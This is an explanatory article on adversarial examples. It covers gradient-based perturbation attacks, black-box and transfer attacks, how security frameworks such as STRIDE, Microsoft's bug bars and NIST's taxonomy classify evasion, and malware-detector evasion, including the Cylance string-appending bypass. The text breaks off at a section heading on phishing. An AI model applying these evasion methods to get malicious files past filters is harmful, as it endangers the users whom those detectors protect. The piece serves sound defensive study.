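# Adversarial examples as security threats: evasion, spoofing and privilege in different systems

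## What an adversarial example is, and what the security categories mean

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has constructed to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer, or a particular answer that the attacker wants. The attacker leaves the model's code and weights (the numbers it acquired in training) unchanged. In the textbook case, the attacker changes the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for a person to see, and an image classifier that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it a different label. Similar attacks exist for program files, recorded speech and text.

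Security engineers classify attacks by what they violate. The classification matters because each kind of violation, such as logging in as somebody else or crashing a server, has its own usual defences. Adversarial examples don't fit neatly into this scheme, because the right category depends on what the system does with the model's output. An attacker can use nearly the same mathematics to get an unwanted message past a spam filter, get a stranger through a face-recognition gate, or make a photo album label a dog as a cat.

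### The problem the attacker solves

Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input and y for its correct label. The attacker looks for a change d, within some allowed set D, such that

f(x + d) ≠ y.

This is an untargeted attack because any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker picks a label t beforehand and needs f(x + d) = t.

Most of the security content is in D, which defines what the attacker can change and by how much. Image researchers usually let every pixel change by at most a small number ε (a limit on the "max norm" of d), or they limit the overall length of d (its "2-norm"). Both limits are approximate ways of requiring that a person would not notice the change. Many attackers don't need to meet that requirement. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin mention printed patches on clothing in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*.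 Anyone can see these patches, but they work because no human is checking the result.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fixed the target label l and asked for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The last condition keeps all m pixel values in the legal range. Solving this problem exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss on the target label (a number that shrinks as the output approaches that label). They searched for a weighting that produced the target label with little distortion. This worked on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. They altered randomly chosen pictures, and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier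 of the time, labelled the altered versions "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065.

The effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Crafted changes with about one-sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to zero.

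### Why small changes are enough

The effect is easy to see in a linear model. Consider one that takes 1,000 numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. Some of the weights are +0.01 and the rest are -0.01, and the original input scores +0.6.

The attacker now changes every input by 0.1, always against the sign of its weight: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is nothing much. But there are 1,000 of them and they all pull the same way, so the score falls by 1.0, from +0.6 to −0.4, and the label flips. (A change of a little over 0.06 per input would already have been enough.)

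If the attacker had picked the signs at random, the thousand small effects would mostly have cancelled. The typical shift would have been √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, leaving the input well within class A. With only 10 inputs, even the most damaging choice of signs would shift the score by just 0.01. The attacker's advantage comes from having many inputs and knowing which way to push each one.

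Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this argument in general form. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, changing each input by ε can move the score by ε × m × n, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

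A neural network is not linear, but most networks behave roughly linearly over short distances, and there the gradient takes over the part of the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one number per pixel, showing whether raising that pixel a little would raise or lower the loss. The same backward pass that trains the network computes it cheaply. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step,

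d = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss and θ stands for the model's weights. On the digit images, with ε = 0.25, one such step made a small neural network wrong on 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On ordinary photographs they could change a large classifier's answer with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. Later attacks repeat the step many times, and after each one they pull the result back inside the allowed set.

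It is less certain that linearity is the real cause than the method's success suggests. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly on networks whose output is linear within each of many small regions. The original picture and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction did. That counts against the claim that the network is simply "too linear". I think the arithmetic about many small pushes still explains why a gradient step is a good first guess, but it doesn't explain why the network's surface looks as it does.

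Another explanation uses geometry and does not depend on neural networks. Bastounis and colleagues consider a simple case in which data points lie at random on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the true class depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive or negative. In high dimensions, almost all the points lie close to the dividing line. With n = 10,000, at most 1% have a first coordinate larger than 0.1 in size, so a small push moves nearly any point across the line, and even a perfectly accurate classifier is fragile. Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and theorems of this kind hold only under their assumptions about the data or the model.

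### Attacking a model from the outside

The gradient step needs the model's weights. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and "black-box" if the attacker has only the model's answers, or less. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, adds a "gray-box" range in between, where the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. Defenders study white-box attacks because they show the worst case, even though such attacks look unrealistic for a commercial service.

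A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient directly but can query the model instead. If the service returns a confidence score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing input values slightly and measuring how the score changes. Doing this one value at a time takes about 1,000 queries for the linear model above and about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so much of the research has tried to reduce the number of queries. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it along the boundary between the two labels, keeping only the steps that the model still gets wrong, until it closely resembles the intended original. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Hiding the scores or limiting the number of queries therefore makes the attack harder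 but doesn't rule it out.

Some attackers can build the input without querying the target. They train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and send the result to the real target in the hope that it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues measured how often this works on handwritten digits. Examples built against one linear classifier caused error rates of 35.9% and 27.3% on two small neural networks, while random noise of the same size caused no errors. When examples built against each network were tested on the other, the error rates were lower, at 20.3% and 6.6%. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection, though an attacker who relies on transfer should expect many failures.

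### From spam filters to image classifiers

Adversarial examples were studied before they had that name. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to 1988, and to two 2004 papers, by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek, which showed adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently used gradients to find such inputs. Biggio's group started from an attacker who wanted malicious inputs to be classified as benign, while Szegedy's group presented a puzzling property of neural networks, with no attacker involved. Much of the later confusion over whether an adversarial example is a security problem or a fact about machine learning is already present in these two papers.

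Researchers soon proposed defences, but most did not last. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples, a method they called adversarial training, and its error rate on one-step attacks dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Many other defences did worse against attacks designed to defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues list one paper that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 defences.

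They name three approaches that have held up, all with drawbacks. Adversarial training takes more computing time and usually loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee against changes up to a certain size, but only for some inputs, and it also lowers accuracy. Formal verification proves properties of the model's output but requires heavy computation.

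Image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Bastounis and colleagues write that experiments suggest the problem affects all convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition over the past decade) and almost any image, and that attackers have the advantage. They also quote a milder conclusion from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found no clear winner between attack and defence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the claim stated in its title. A designer who exposes an ordinary, undefended classifier to a motivated attacker should assume that the attacker can choose its answers.

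### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and STRIDE

Security categories describe what an attacker gains by choosing a model's answer. The oldest are confidentiality, integrity and availability. A US federal statute, available on govinfo, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. In a payroll database, a stranger who reads the salaries breaches confidentiality, an employee who raises his own salary without authorisation breaches integrity, and an attacker who takes the database offline breaches availability.

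Microsoft's STRIDE scheme is more detailed. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, proposed it to the company's product teams as a way to find threats while a product was still being designed. The name is an acronym for six threats, each of which violates one property that a secure system should have. The pairing below follows Shostack's (2007) *stride chart*, and most of the examples come from that chart and the 1999 memo.

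| Threat | Property it violates | Ordinary software example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system has established who the user is | A web page copies a log-on screen and collects passwords, and its owner then logs in with them |
| Tampering | Integrity: only the right people change data or code, in appropriate ways | Someone alters a program library on disk, or a packet crossing the network |
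| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: people cannot act and later deny it | A user deletes a sensitive file on a system that keeps no log, and denies having done so |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the intended people see the data | Someone publishes a company's customer list on a web site |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system is ready when people need it | An attacker's packets tie up the processor and the web site stops responding |
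| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: the system allows each user certain actions and refuses others | A user with a limited account gains an administrator's powers |

Three of the six STRIDE categories are attacks on the three properties in the triad. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) recommends thinking of STRIDE in terms of the triad. The other three categories concern who somebody is, what that person is allowed to do (their privilege) and whether anyone can prove later what they did.

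To apply the scheme, engineers draw a diagram of how data moves through a system and mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues give the example in *Threat Modeling* of a company whose salespeople send accounting files from their laptops to a central server. The boundary runs between the laptops and the server because an attacker may control what arrives from outside. The engineers then check each process, data store and data flow for threats it is open to.

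The categories overlap even here. If someone deletes a salesperson's machine from the server's list, that person can no longer register sales. Hernan and colleagues classify this as tampering, but they note that it could also be modelled as denial of service and advise readers not to get too hung up on terminology. One threat can also lead to another, since anyone who can pose as the administrator can shut the system down. Mead's *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* describes a study of several threat-modelling methods with more than 250 participants, in which teams using STRIDE varied greatly in which threats they reported. Some of the disagreement over adversarial examples is therefore not specific to machine learning.

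### Spoofing and evasion, each in two senses

In STRIDE, spoofing means identity spoofing, in which a system accepts someone or something under a false identity. The 1999 memo describes it in terms of false credentials and subverted log-ons. Engineers who work with sensors also use "spoofing" for feeding a device a forged physical signal, such as a laser pulse timed so that a car's laser scanner registers an obstacle where the road is empty. This is signal spoofing, and it doesn't require logging in as someone else. An attack can involve both kinds, as when a forged radio message also carries a false sender's name, but a defence against one may not stop the other, since a password, for example, does not protect a laser scanner from forged pulses.

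Evasion has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means getting an input past a model meant to detect or block it, such as a spam filter. In the broad sense, which NIST's taxonomy uses, it covers adversarial examples against any deployed predictive model, whatever its purpose. Getting a virus scanner to label a malicious program harmless is evasion in both senses. Getting a photo album to label a panda as another animal is evasion only in the broad sense, because the album isn't meant to detect or block pandas. The narrow sense is more useful for describing what an attacker has gained.

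### Where a crafted input fits badly

The security categories describe broken rules about identity, data or access, and the word "unauthorized" recurs in them. For example, a federal table of security impacts, in a copy from the California Department of Technology (2017), rates the harm from "unauthorized disclosure" of information and from its unauthorised modification or destruction.

It is hard to name the rule someone breaks by uploading an adversarial photograph to a website that labels pictures. She uses her own account and the upload form provided for everyone. The file is a valid image, and she is free to alter the pixels of her own picture. The model gives the wrong label, but the program runs exactly as written, and the site's code and the model's weights are unchanged.

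Older attacks also use a program's ordinary inputs. In a buffer overrun, an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for, and the surplus ends up running as code. Kohnfelder and Garg classify this as elevation of privilege because the attacker's data was never supposed to run as part of a trusted program. A programmer can identify the missing length check and add it. The mislabelled photograph has no equivalent fix, because the correct answer is defined only by the designers' intentions and the labels of the training pictures, and neither gives a rule that a program could check for every new image.

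A broad reading of integrity would cover this case. The 1999 memo's account of tampering includes "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly", which arguably describes getting a site to store the wrong label in its database. NIST's taxonomy also classes evasion as an integrity violation, because the attacker has forced the system to misperform. But on this reading every successful adversarial example violates integrity, including the one in the photo album, so the category no longer separates a nuisance from a break-in. On the strict reading, the uploader has tampered with nothing, and any violation must occur later, when the site uses the label to decide what somebody may see, publish or do.

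## How security teams have filed the same attack under different headings

Engineers who handle security reports have to categorize each flaw so that someone can decide how urgent it is and who will fix it. Since 2019, several have published how they classify attacks that use slightly altered inputs, the simplest kind of adversarial example, which they usually call perturbation attacks. They have variously likened these attacks to elevation of privilege and denial of service, called them spoofing, tampering and a loss of integrity, and in some circumstances declined to treat them as vulnerabilities.

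### Microsoft's two answers of November 2019

In November 2019 Microsoft published two companion documents, a catalogue of the ways machine learning can fail and a guide for engineers who review the security of product designs. The guide follows the catalogue's list of attacks, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar worked on both.

The guide *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) describes perturbation as a breach of "model input integrity" that damages the model's performance as a classifier and whose result "isn't necessarily an access violation or EOP" (elevation of privilege). It divides the attack into four variants and gives each a severity and a "traditional parallel", the ordinary software attack it most resembles. It lists adversarial examples in the physical world separately.

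| Variant | What the attacker does | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | Builds an input, perhaps one that looks like noise, which the model places in a class where it does not belong | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Source/target misclassification | Gets a chosen label for a given input, so that a malicious sample goes undetected, for instance | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
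| Random misclassification | Gets any label except the correct one | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Confidence reduction | Lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, or swamps staff with false alarms | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Physical-world example | Shines coloured light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car no longer recognises it | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |

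So the attack isn't necessarily elevation of privilege, yet Marshall and colleagues give elevation of privilege as the parallel for two of its four variants, because the attacker "is now in control of your model". This stretches the term. Elevating privileges in ordinary software lets an attacker do things that the system previously prevented. An attacker who makes a classifier return "cat" has chosen the answer to one question that he was already allowed to ask. He gains power over the system only if another component acts on the word "cat", for example by unlocking a cat flap, and Marshall and colleagues don't describe such a component in the variants.

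The line between targeted and random misclassification causes more trouble, because it disappears when a model has only two labels. A targeted attacker needs one particular wrong label and a random attacker accepts any of them, which matters when the model has a thousand labels. But a spam filter has only one wrong answer for a spam message, so either attacker succeeds by getting the message delivered. Marshall and colleagues use mail filtering to illustrate the source/target variant, which they rate Critical. Under their definition of random misclassification, the same attack could also be rated Important.

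Their stop sign example raises the same difficulty with more than two labels. The car drives on if the model classifies the sign as anything else, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a particular wrong label, yet the entry is rated Critical. Its severity evidently comes from what the car does next. "Remote code execution" can't be meant literally here either, since it means running one's own program on someone else's machine, and shining light on a road sign doesn't run any program of the attacker's. The comparison reasonably conveys urgency, but an engineer who took it as a description of how the attack works would look for the wrong bug.

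One of their examples is ordinary denial of service. Trolls use certain words in a way that leads an automated moderator to ban those words, and users whose names match a banned word lose access. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) repeat this example in a supplement to Microsoft's "bug bar", the list the company's engineers use to rank reported flaws. The supplement puts it in the same entry as the misfiled mail and the flood of false alarms, although the three have little in common except that an attacker crafted the input.

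In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) list 11 deliberate attacks and note whether each violates the "traditional technological notion of access/authorization". They say that perturbation does not, even in its physical version, which they illustrate with printed eyewear that fools face recognition. They reason that the attacker prepares the altered input offline and then submits it as any legitimate user would. They hedge this a little in the longer version of the catalogue, where they write that "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system", and they limit the claim about special privileges to black-box attacks.

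The last attack on their list shows that this column records how an attack works, not what the attacker gains. An adversary sends a corrupt image to a recognition system and gets a wrong label, but the image works by exploiting an ordinary software bug, such as a buffer overflow, in a library that the system uses. The answer for this attack is yes. Two attackers could therefore upload images through the same form and get the same wrong label, but one attack would be marked yes and the other no.

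Siva Kumar and colleagues also file perturbation under integrity, which they define as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the machine-learning system. A perturbation attacker does not modify any part of that system, so the label fits only if the query counts as part of it. The phrase "model input integrity" in the guide suggests that it does, but the attacker owns the query.

### Spoofing, tampering and a picture of a husky

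In 2020, the security researcher Johann Rehberger modelled the threats to Husky AI, a small web application he had built to judge whether an uploaded picture shows a husky. For Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, he drew the application in Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, which proposed 96 threats, and used STRIDE to brainstorm and classify the ones that mattered. He wrote that most attacks specific to machine learning were easy to place, except perturbation. He decided to call it spoofing because the adversary tries to trick the algorithm. But the post's appendix puts the threat that someone finds pictures wrongly labelled as huskies under "Tampering (Perturbation)".

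A STRIDE category is useful partly because it points an engineer towards a defence, and neither spoofing nor tampering does that here. Both labels are understandable, since the picture passes for something it is not and somebody may have altered its pixels. But the usual defence against spoofing is authentication, which doesn't help the model determine whether a picture shows a husky. Against tampering, engineers use checksums and signatures, which reveal changes made after the sender released the file. Here the sender made the change before releasing the file, so it would pass the check.

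Rehberger proposes one countermeasure, a limit on the rate of requests, which would slow down anyone trying images by brute force. He had not built it yet, and he listed the threat as unmitigated. Rate limits are a familiar tool against denial of service, so an engineer who started from either of his two headings would probably not have thought of one first.

Another threat in his appendix shows how a category can help in choosing a defense. He files a buffer overflow in the image-processing code under tampering and elevation of privilege, and suggests running that code in a sandbox, a confined environment where hostile code can do little damage. Calling a false husky "spoofing" doesn't suggest a comparable defense, though the stakes in Husky AI are so low that the choice of heading hardly matters.

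### The altered X-ray and the attacker's position

Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate perturbation with a medical example in which noise added to an X-ray image changes the model's prediction from normal to abnormal. Adam Shostack, who had published the STRIDE chart in 2007, objected to this example in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He imagined a system that keeps its scans in a store of clinical images. Even if a scan leaked to Instagram and an attacker altered the copy, the attacker would need permission to write to the store to put it back and do any harm. Shostack therefore argued that the attack does need special privileges, and that altering the image is already tampering, a very traditional kind of misuse.

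The answer depends on the attacker's position. An outsider who has only a copy of the input can perturb it as skilfully as he likes, but the result will never reach the hospital's model.

An intruder who can write to the store is in a much stronger position. If she logged in with a doctor's stolen password, she committed identity spoofing before the model was involved, and changing the scan is clearly tampering. She doesn't need an adversarial example, because she could replace the scan with one from a patient who really is ill. The one advantage of a small perturbation is that a radiologist who looks at the scan will probably not notice it.

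A clinic might alter its own scans before sending them to an insurer whose model decides which treatments to pay for. This can still be called tampering, since a scan is a medical record and the clinic should not have changed it. But no access control at the insurer would have stopped the clinic, which is supposed to submit scans and already has the privilege it needs. Siva Kumar and colleagues' answer, that the attacker violates no notion of access, is therefore right for the insurer's system.

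The claim suits a service that accepts images from anyone, but most readers will place the accompanying example inside a hospital. Shostack asked for either a diagram showing the system and the attacker's location or an exact statement of what "misuse" and "traditional notions" mean. The diagram seems better, because the outsider, the intruder and the clinic could all hold the same altered file, and definitions could distinguish them only by saying where each one is in relation to the system.

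Shostack wrote that he would not expect an analysis centred on STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. This supports having a separate list of machine-learning attacks, at least as a prompt for people who have never seen one. He left open whether such attacks are best treated as subsets of the STRIDE categories or need a new model, and said he was exploring the first option in his own teaching.

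### Microsoft's turn to effects

Four years after the guide, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) gave perturbation its own heading instead of a traditional parallel. The classification came from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives reports of flaws in the company's products. It listed "input perturbation" as one of two types of "inference manipulation", a category for attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. The other type was command injection, in which the attacker inserts an instruction to the model in text or in a specially crafted image.

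The old categories still apply in their usual sense. Changing a model's stored weights is tampering, stealing them through a badly configured storage account is information disclosure, and sending an input that makes the model respond slowly is denial of service.

Microsoft counts a report as input perturbation only if the reporter shows a clear alteration of valid inputs that consistently produces incorrect outputs and has a "demonstrable security impact". Severity depends on how the product uses the manipulated response, and is higher if the product shows it to other users or uses it to make decisions about them. If only the attacker sees the response, the report is out of scope, and Microsoft asks researchers to send it to the product team as a non-security bug.

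This repairs the weakness in the 2019 ratings. Two spammers who get the same message into the same inbox now get the same rating, even if one wanted a particular label and the other would have accepted any error. Microsoft's ordinary classification for Windows already used a similar idea. It rates a flaw at a higher class if the flaw can be combined with intended behaviour to reach that class. A gate that opens when a classifier returns the right name is behaving as designed, but that design lets an unauthorised person in when the classifier returns that name by mistake.

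A later version is more specific about the effects. Microsoft now rates input perturbation Critical if it lets an attacker extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft rates input perturbation lower still if it only lets an attacker influence or manipulate the output. It assesses harmful or misleading content separately, deciding whether a case is in scope for investigation but not assigning a severity.

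The table lists the same effects for prompt injection, with the same ratings. The technique determines which row a report belongs in but doesn't affect the report's severity.

These effects fit an AI assistant that can read a user's mail and send messages better than they fit the classic adversarial example. Microsoft illustrates input perturbation with an image that a classifier mislabels, and it is hard to see how a mislabelled image would by itself extract anyone's data. The stop sign example that the 2019 guide rated Critical matches neither of the two upper levels, since a car that fails to stop at a junction has not, in any ordinary sense, taken a privileged action on behalf of another user. Microsoft reserves the right to classify issues the document doesn't cover at its own discretion, and it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. A carmaker that adopted the table would still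 have to write its own list of effects.

Microsoft has also changed how it classifies prompt extraction, the recovery of a model's hidden instructions. In 2023 it included prompt extraction among its new types of vulnerability, but in the later version it no longer considers it one. The technique is the same in both versions. The company changed its view of whether those instructions need protecting, which suggests how much these classifications depend on policy.

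### Why NIST lists one attack once and another four times

In the taxonomy that NIST published in 2025, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along several dimensions, among them the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. The taxonomy contains no severity ratings, and they decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends too much on the application.

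In their index of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues list evasion under one goal, violating integrity. They list prompt injection by the system's own user under four: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, which means getting around restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative model. They explain in the main text that some attacks appear more than once because one technique can serve several goals. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of the index, but the main text also treats evasion as a violation of integrity.

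Vassilev and colleagues list one kind of harm for evasion and four for prompt injection largely because they define the two attacks differently, so the counts don't show that a crafted image can do fewer kinds of harm than a crafted sentence. They define evasion by its result, a changed prediction, which always violates integrity in their broad sense of the word. But they define prompt injection by its method, combining untrusted text with instructions from someone more trusted, which an attacker can use for any purpose.

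Attackers can also use crafted inputs to attack a predictive model's availability. Some inputs make the model use far more time and electricity than usual, and the attacker only needs to be able to send queries. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks and list them under availability. If they had defined evasion as "any crafted input to a deployed model", evasion would have appeared under at least two headings.

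The broad heading of evasion also covers attacks that differ in a way that matters greatly when a camera controls a door. Vassilev and colleagues count as evasion both printed glasses that stop a camera from recognising the wearer and printed glasses that make the wearer pass for another person. Only the second kind is identity spoofing in the STRIDE sense.

For each attack, the taxonomy names the capability the attacker needs, which is close to what Shostack wanted to see in a diagram. "Testing data control" means the attacker can alter the inputs that a deployed model receives. "Query access" means he can submit his own inputs and read the outputs, and "resource control" means he can change documents or web pages that the model will later take in. The intruder at the hospital and the clinic that bills the insurer both have testing data control. The taxonomy does not record whether an attacker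 was allowed to have that control, so a security team would have to add this information.

Other catalogues classify attacks differently again. ATLAS, a knowledge base kept by the research organisation MITRE, records individual cases. In one, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned to get past the real one. Microsoft compared its 2023 categories with ATLAS, with NIST's taxonomy and with a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security community, and found many similarities but not always a one-to-one match. Several of OWASP's risks corresponded to Microsoft's new categories, while others belonged under headings that Microsoft already used for ordinary software.

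### One spam message under each scheme

To test whether the schemes conflict, the table applies each of them to the same case. A sender rewords an advertisement until a company's mail filter labels it harmless, and it arrives in an employee's inbox. The sender has not broken into any system, and the filter is unchanged.

| Scheme | Question | Answer for the message |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Did the sender violate a traditional notion of access? | No |
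| Marshall and colleagues | Which familiar attack does it resemble, and how urgent is it? | Remote elevation of privilege, Critical |
| Embrace the Red | Which STRIDE category comes nearest? | Spoofing or tampering |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Which property of the system has failed? | Integrity |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Does the wrong answer affect anyone besides the attacker? | Yes, so it is in scope |
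| Microsoft, later version | What can the attacker now do to another user? | Influence what the filter returns, and nothing more so far |

Everyone on this list would agree on what happened to the message. Most of the answers can be correct at once because some concern the sender's route, others the property that failed, and others the consequence for the employee. A team that writes "integrity" in its report and a team that writes "no access violation" may both be describing the same event accurately.

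The 2019 rating of "Critical" is harder to reconcile with the rest. An advertisement in one inbox is a nuisance, so the rating makes sense only if we assume the next message will carry something worse. If that message causes an AI assistant to forward the employee's files, Microsoft's later scheme would also rate the attack Critical, but because of the files. Unlike the 2019 scheme, the later one doesn't treat control over a model's answer as serious in itself. The argument for the later scheme is stronger, because a rating that ignores consequences would put the advertisement and the stolen files at the same level.

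The schemes also differ on errors that affect only the person who caused them. Vassilev and colleagues still class the mislabelled picture in a photo album as an integrity violation, but Microsoft treats it as an ordinary product bug if only the person who altered the picture sees the label.

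## Malware and phishing filters

Malware scanners and phishing detectors are built to block content that attackers are trying to get past them, so "evasion" applies here in its narrow sense. The attacker also has more freedom than someone who alters a photograph. He wrote the file or page himself, he can change any part of it by any amount, and nobody will compare it with an earlier version. It only has to keep working, which for malware may mean stealing passwords and for a phishing page means persuading visitors to type them in. This requirement replaces the limit ε on each pixel and is much harder to express mathematically.

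### From a list of features to a working program

Many malware detectors turn a program into a list of numbers, called features, and score that list. For example, a feature might be 1 if the program asks for permission to send text messages and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of actual programs the problem space. A gradient method can find a list that the model scores as harmless, but the attacker needs a program that produces that list and still does its job, and such a program may not exist.

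A hypothetical detector for phone apps adds up weights and flags any app scoring above zero. Permission to send texts counts +0.9, a hidden icon +0.4, a calendar screen −0.8 and a photo editor −0.7. A malicious app that hides its icon and sends texts to expensive numbers scores +1.3. In feature space, the attacker could delete the text permission and add a calendar, for a score of −0.4, but the app could then no longer send texts and would earn him nothing. If he keeps the permission and adds both the calendar and the photo editor, their weights should lower the score to −0.2. However, the photo editor needs access to stored pictures, and that permission counts +0.3. The finished app scores +0.1, so the detector still flags it and he has to find something else to add.

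Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put this in general form. Write z for the program, φ(z) for its list of features and T for everything the attacker does to the program. The new list is

φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + d + η,

where d is the change he wanted and η stands for the "side-effect features", which had to change too so that the program would remain valid. The picture permission is one of these. He usually can't calculate η in advance, and it can move the score in either direction.

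The attacker must find a transformation T that makes the model label the program harmless while meeting four constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues developed these constraints mainly for software, but they apply equally well to a phishing page.

| Constraint | In a malicious program | In a phishing page |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: the attacker is able to make the change | He can add code, but may be unable to remove any without breaking the program | He can change any text or image, but can't use the bank's own web address |
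| Preserved semantics: the object still does what he needs | It still steals the files | The form still sends him the password |
| Plausibility: it looks genuine to a person who inspects it | An analyst takes it for an ordinary app | A visitor takes it for the bank's page |
| Robustness to preprocessing: ordinary processing doesn't undo the change | The change survives a tool that strips out unused code | The change survives when the detector shrinks the screenshot |

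No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by a set of tests that the old and new versions must both pass. They also use the constraints to find weaknesses in earlier attacks. One attack only added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions, and a defender could remove these entries by looking for permissions that the app never used.

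They prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. A feature-space attack does not always guarantee a problem-space attack, because the attacker may have no way to build a program with the required features. It does if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value independently of the others. This is true of the pixels in a digital image, which helps explain why so much research has used images, but it is rarely true of software.

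Pierazzi and colleagues evaded DREBIN, an Android malware detector that applies a linear model to a list of an app's components. Assuming full knowledge of the detector, they copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They only added code, so that the malicious part would keep working. In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps, producing an evasive app took a few minutes on average. They also evaded a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features.

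### The Cylance bypass of 2019

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber described a simple way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify program files. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they analysed the product's engine and found that it relied heavily on strings, the runs of text inside a file, and had a strong bias towards one video game. When they appended strings from the game's main program to malicious files, the product scored many of those files as harmless.

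Adding text to the end of the malware met the constraints with little effort. The attacker didn't have to rewrite it, and the result didn't have to convince a person.

The success rate depends on who measured it. In its summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Skylight claims success with all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's public note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the reported rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal testing as 50%. Even at the lower rate, an attacker with three different malicious programs would get at least one past the filter seven times out of eight, if each attempt succeeded independently.

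Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, reported that Skylight had not told Cylance before publishing. Cylance released a patch three days after publication. The patch added checks for manipulated features to the software that reads each file, changed the model to detect features that carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to tamper with. Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass" and said it had fully fixed the flaw.

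The CERT Coordination Center was less confident. It expected the patch to stop these particular strings and make similar bypasses harder to find, but thought an attacker could almost certainly still evade detection using the remaining features. It based this on an analogy with neural networks for face recognition and driving, and acknowledged knowing of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits an attacker more than in those applications. It recommended keeping signatures and rules alongside machine learning and also checking files at another point, such as the mail server. This is sensible even if the analogy fails, because there is no particular reason to expect a string that fools the neural network to fool a signature too.

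### What phishers do to their pages

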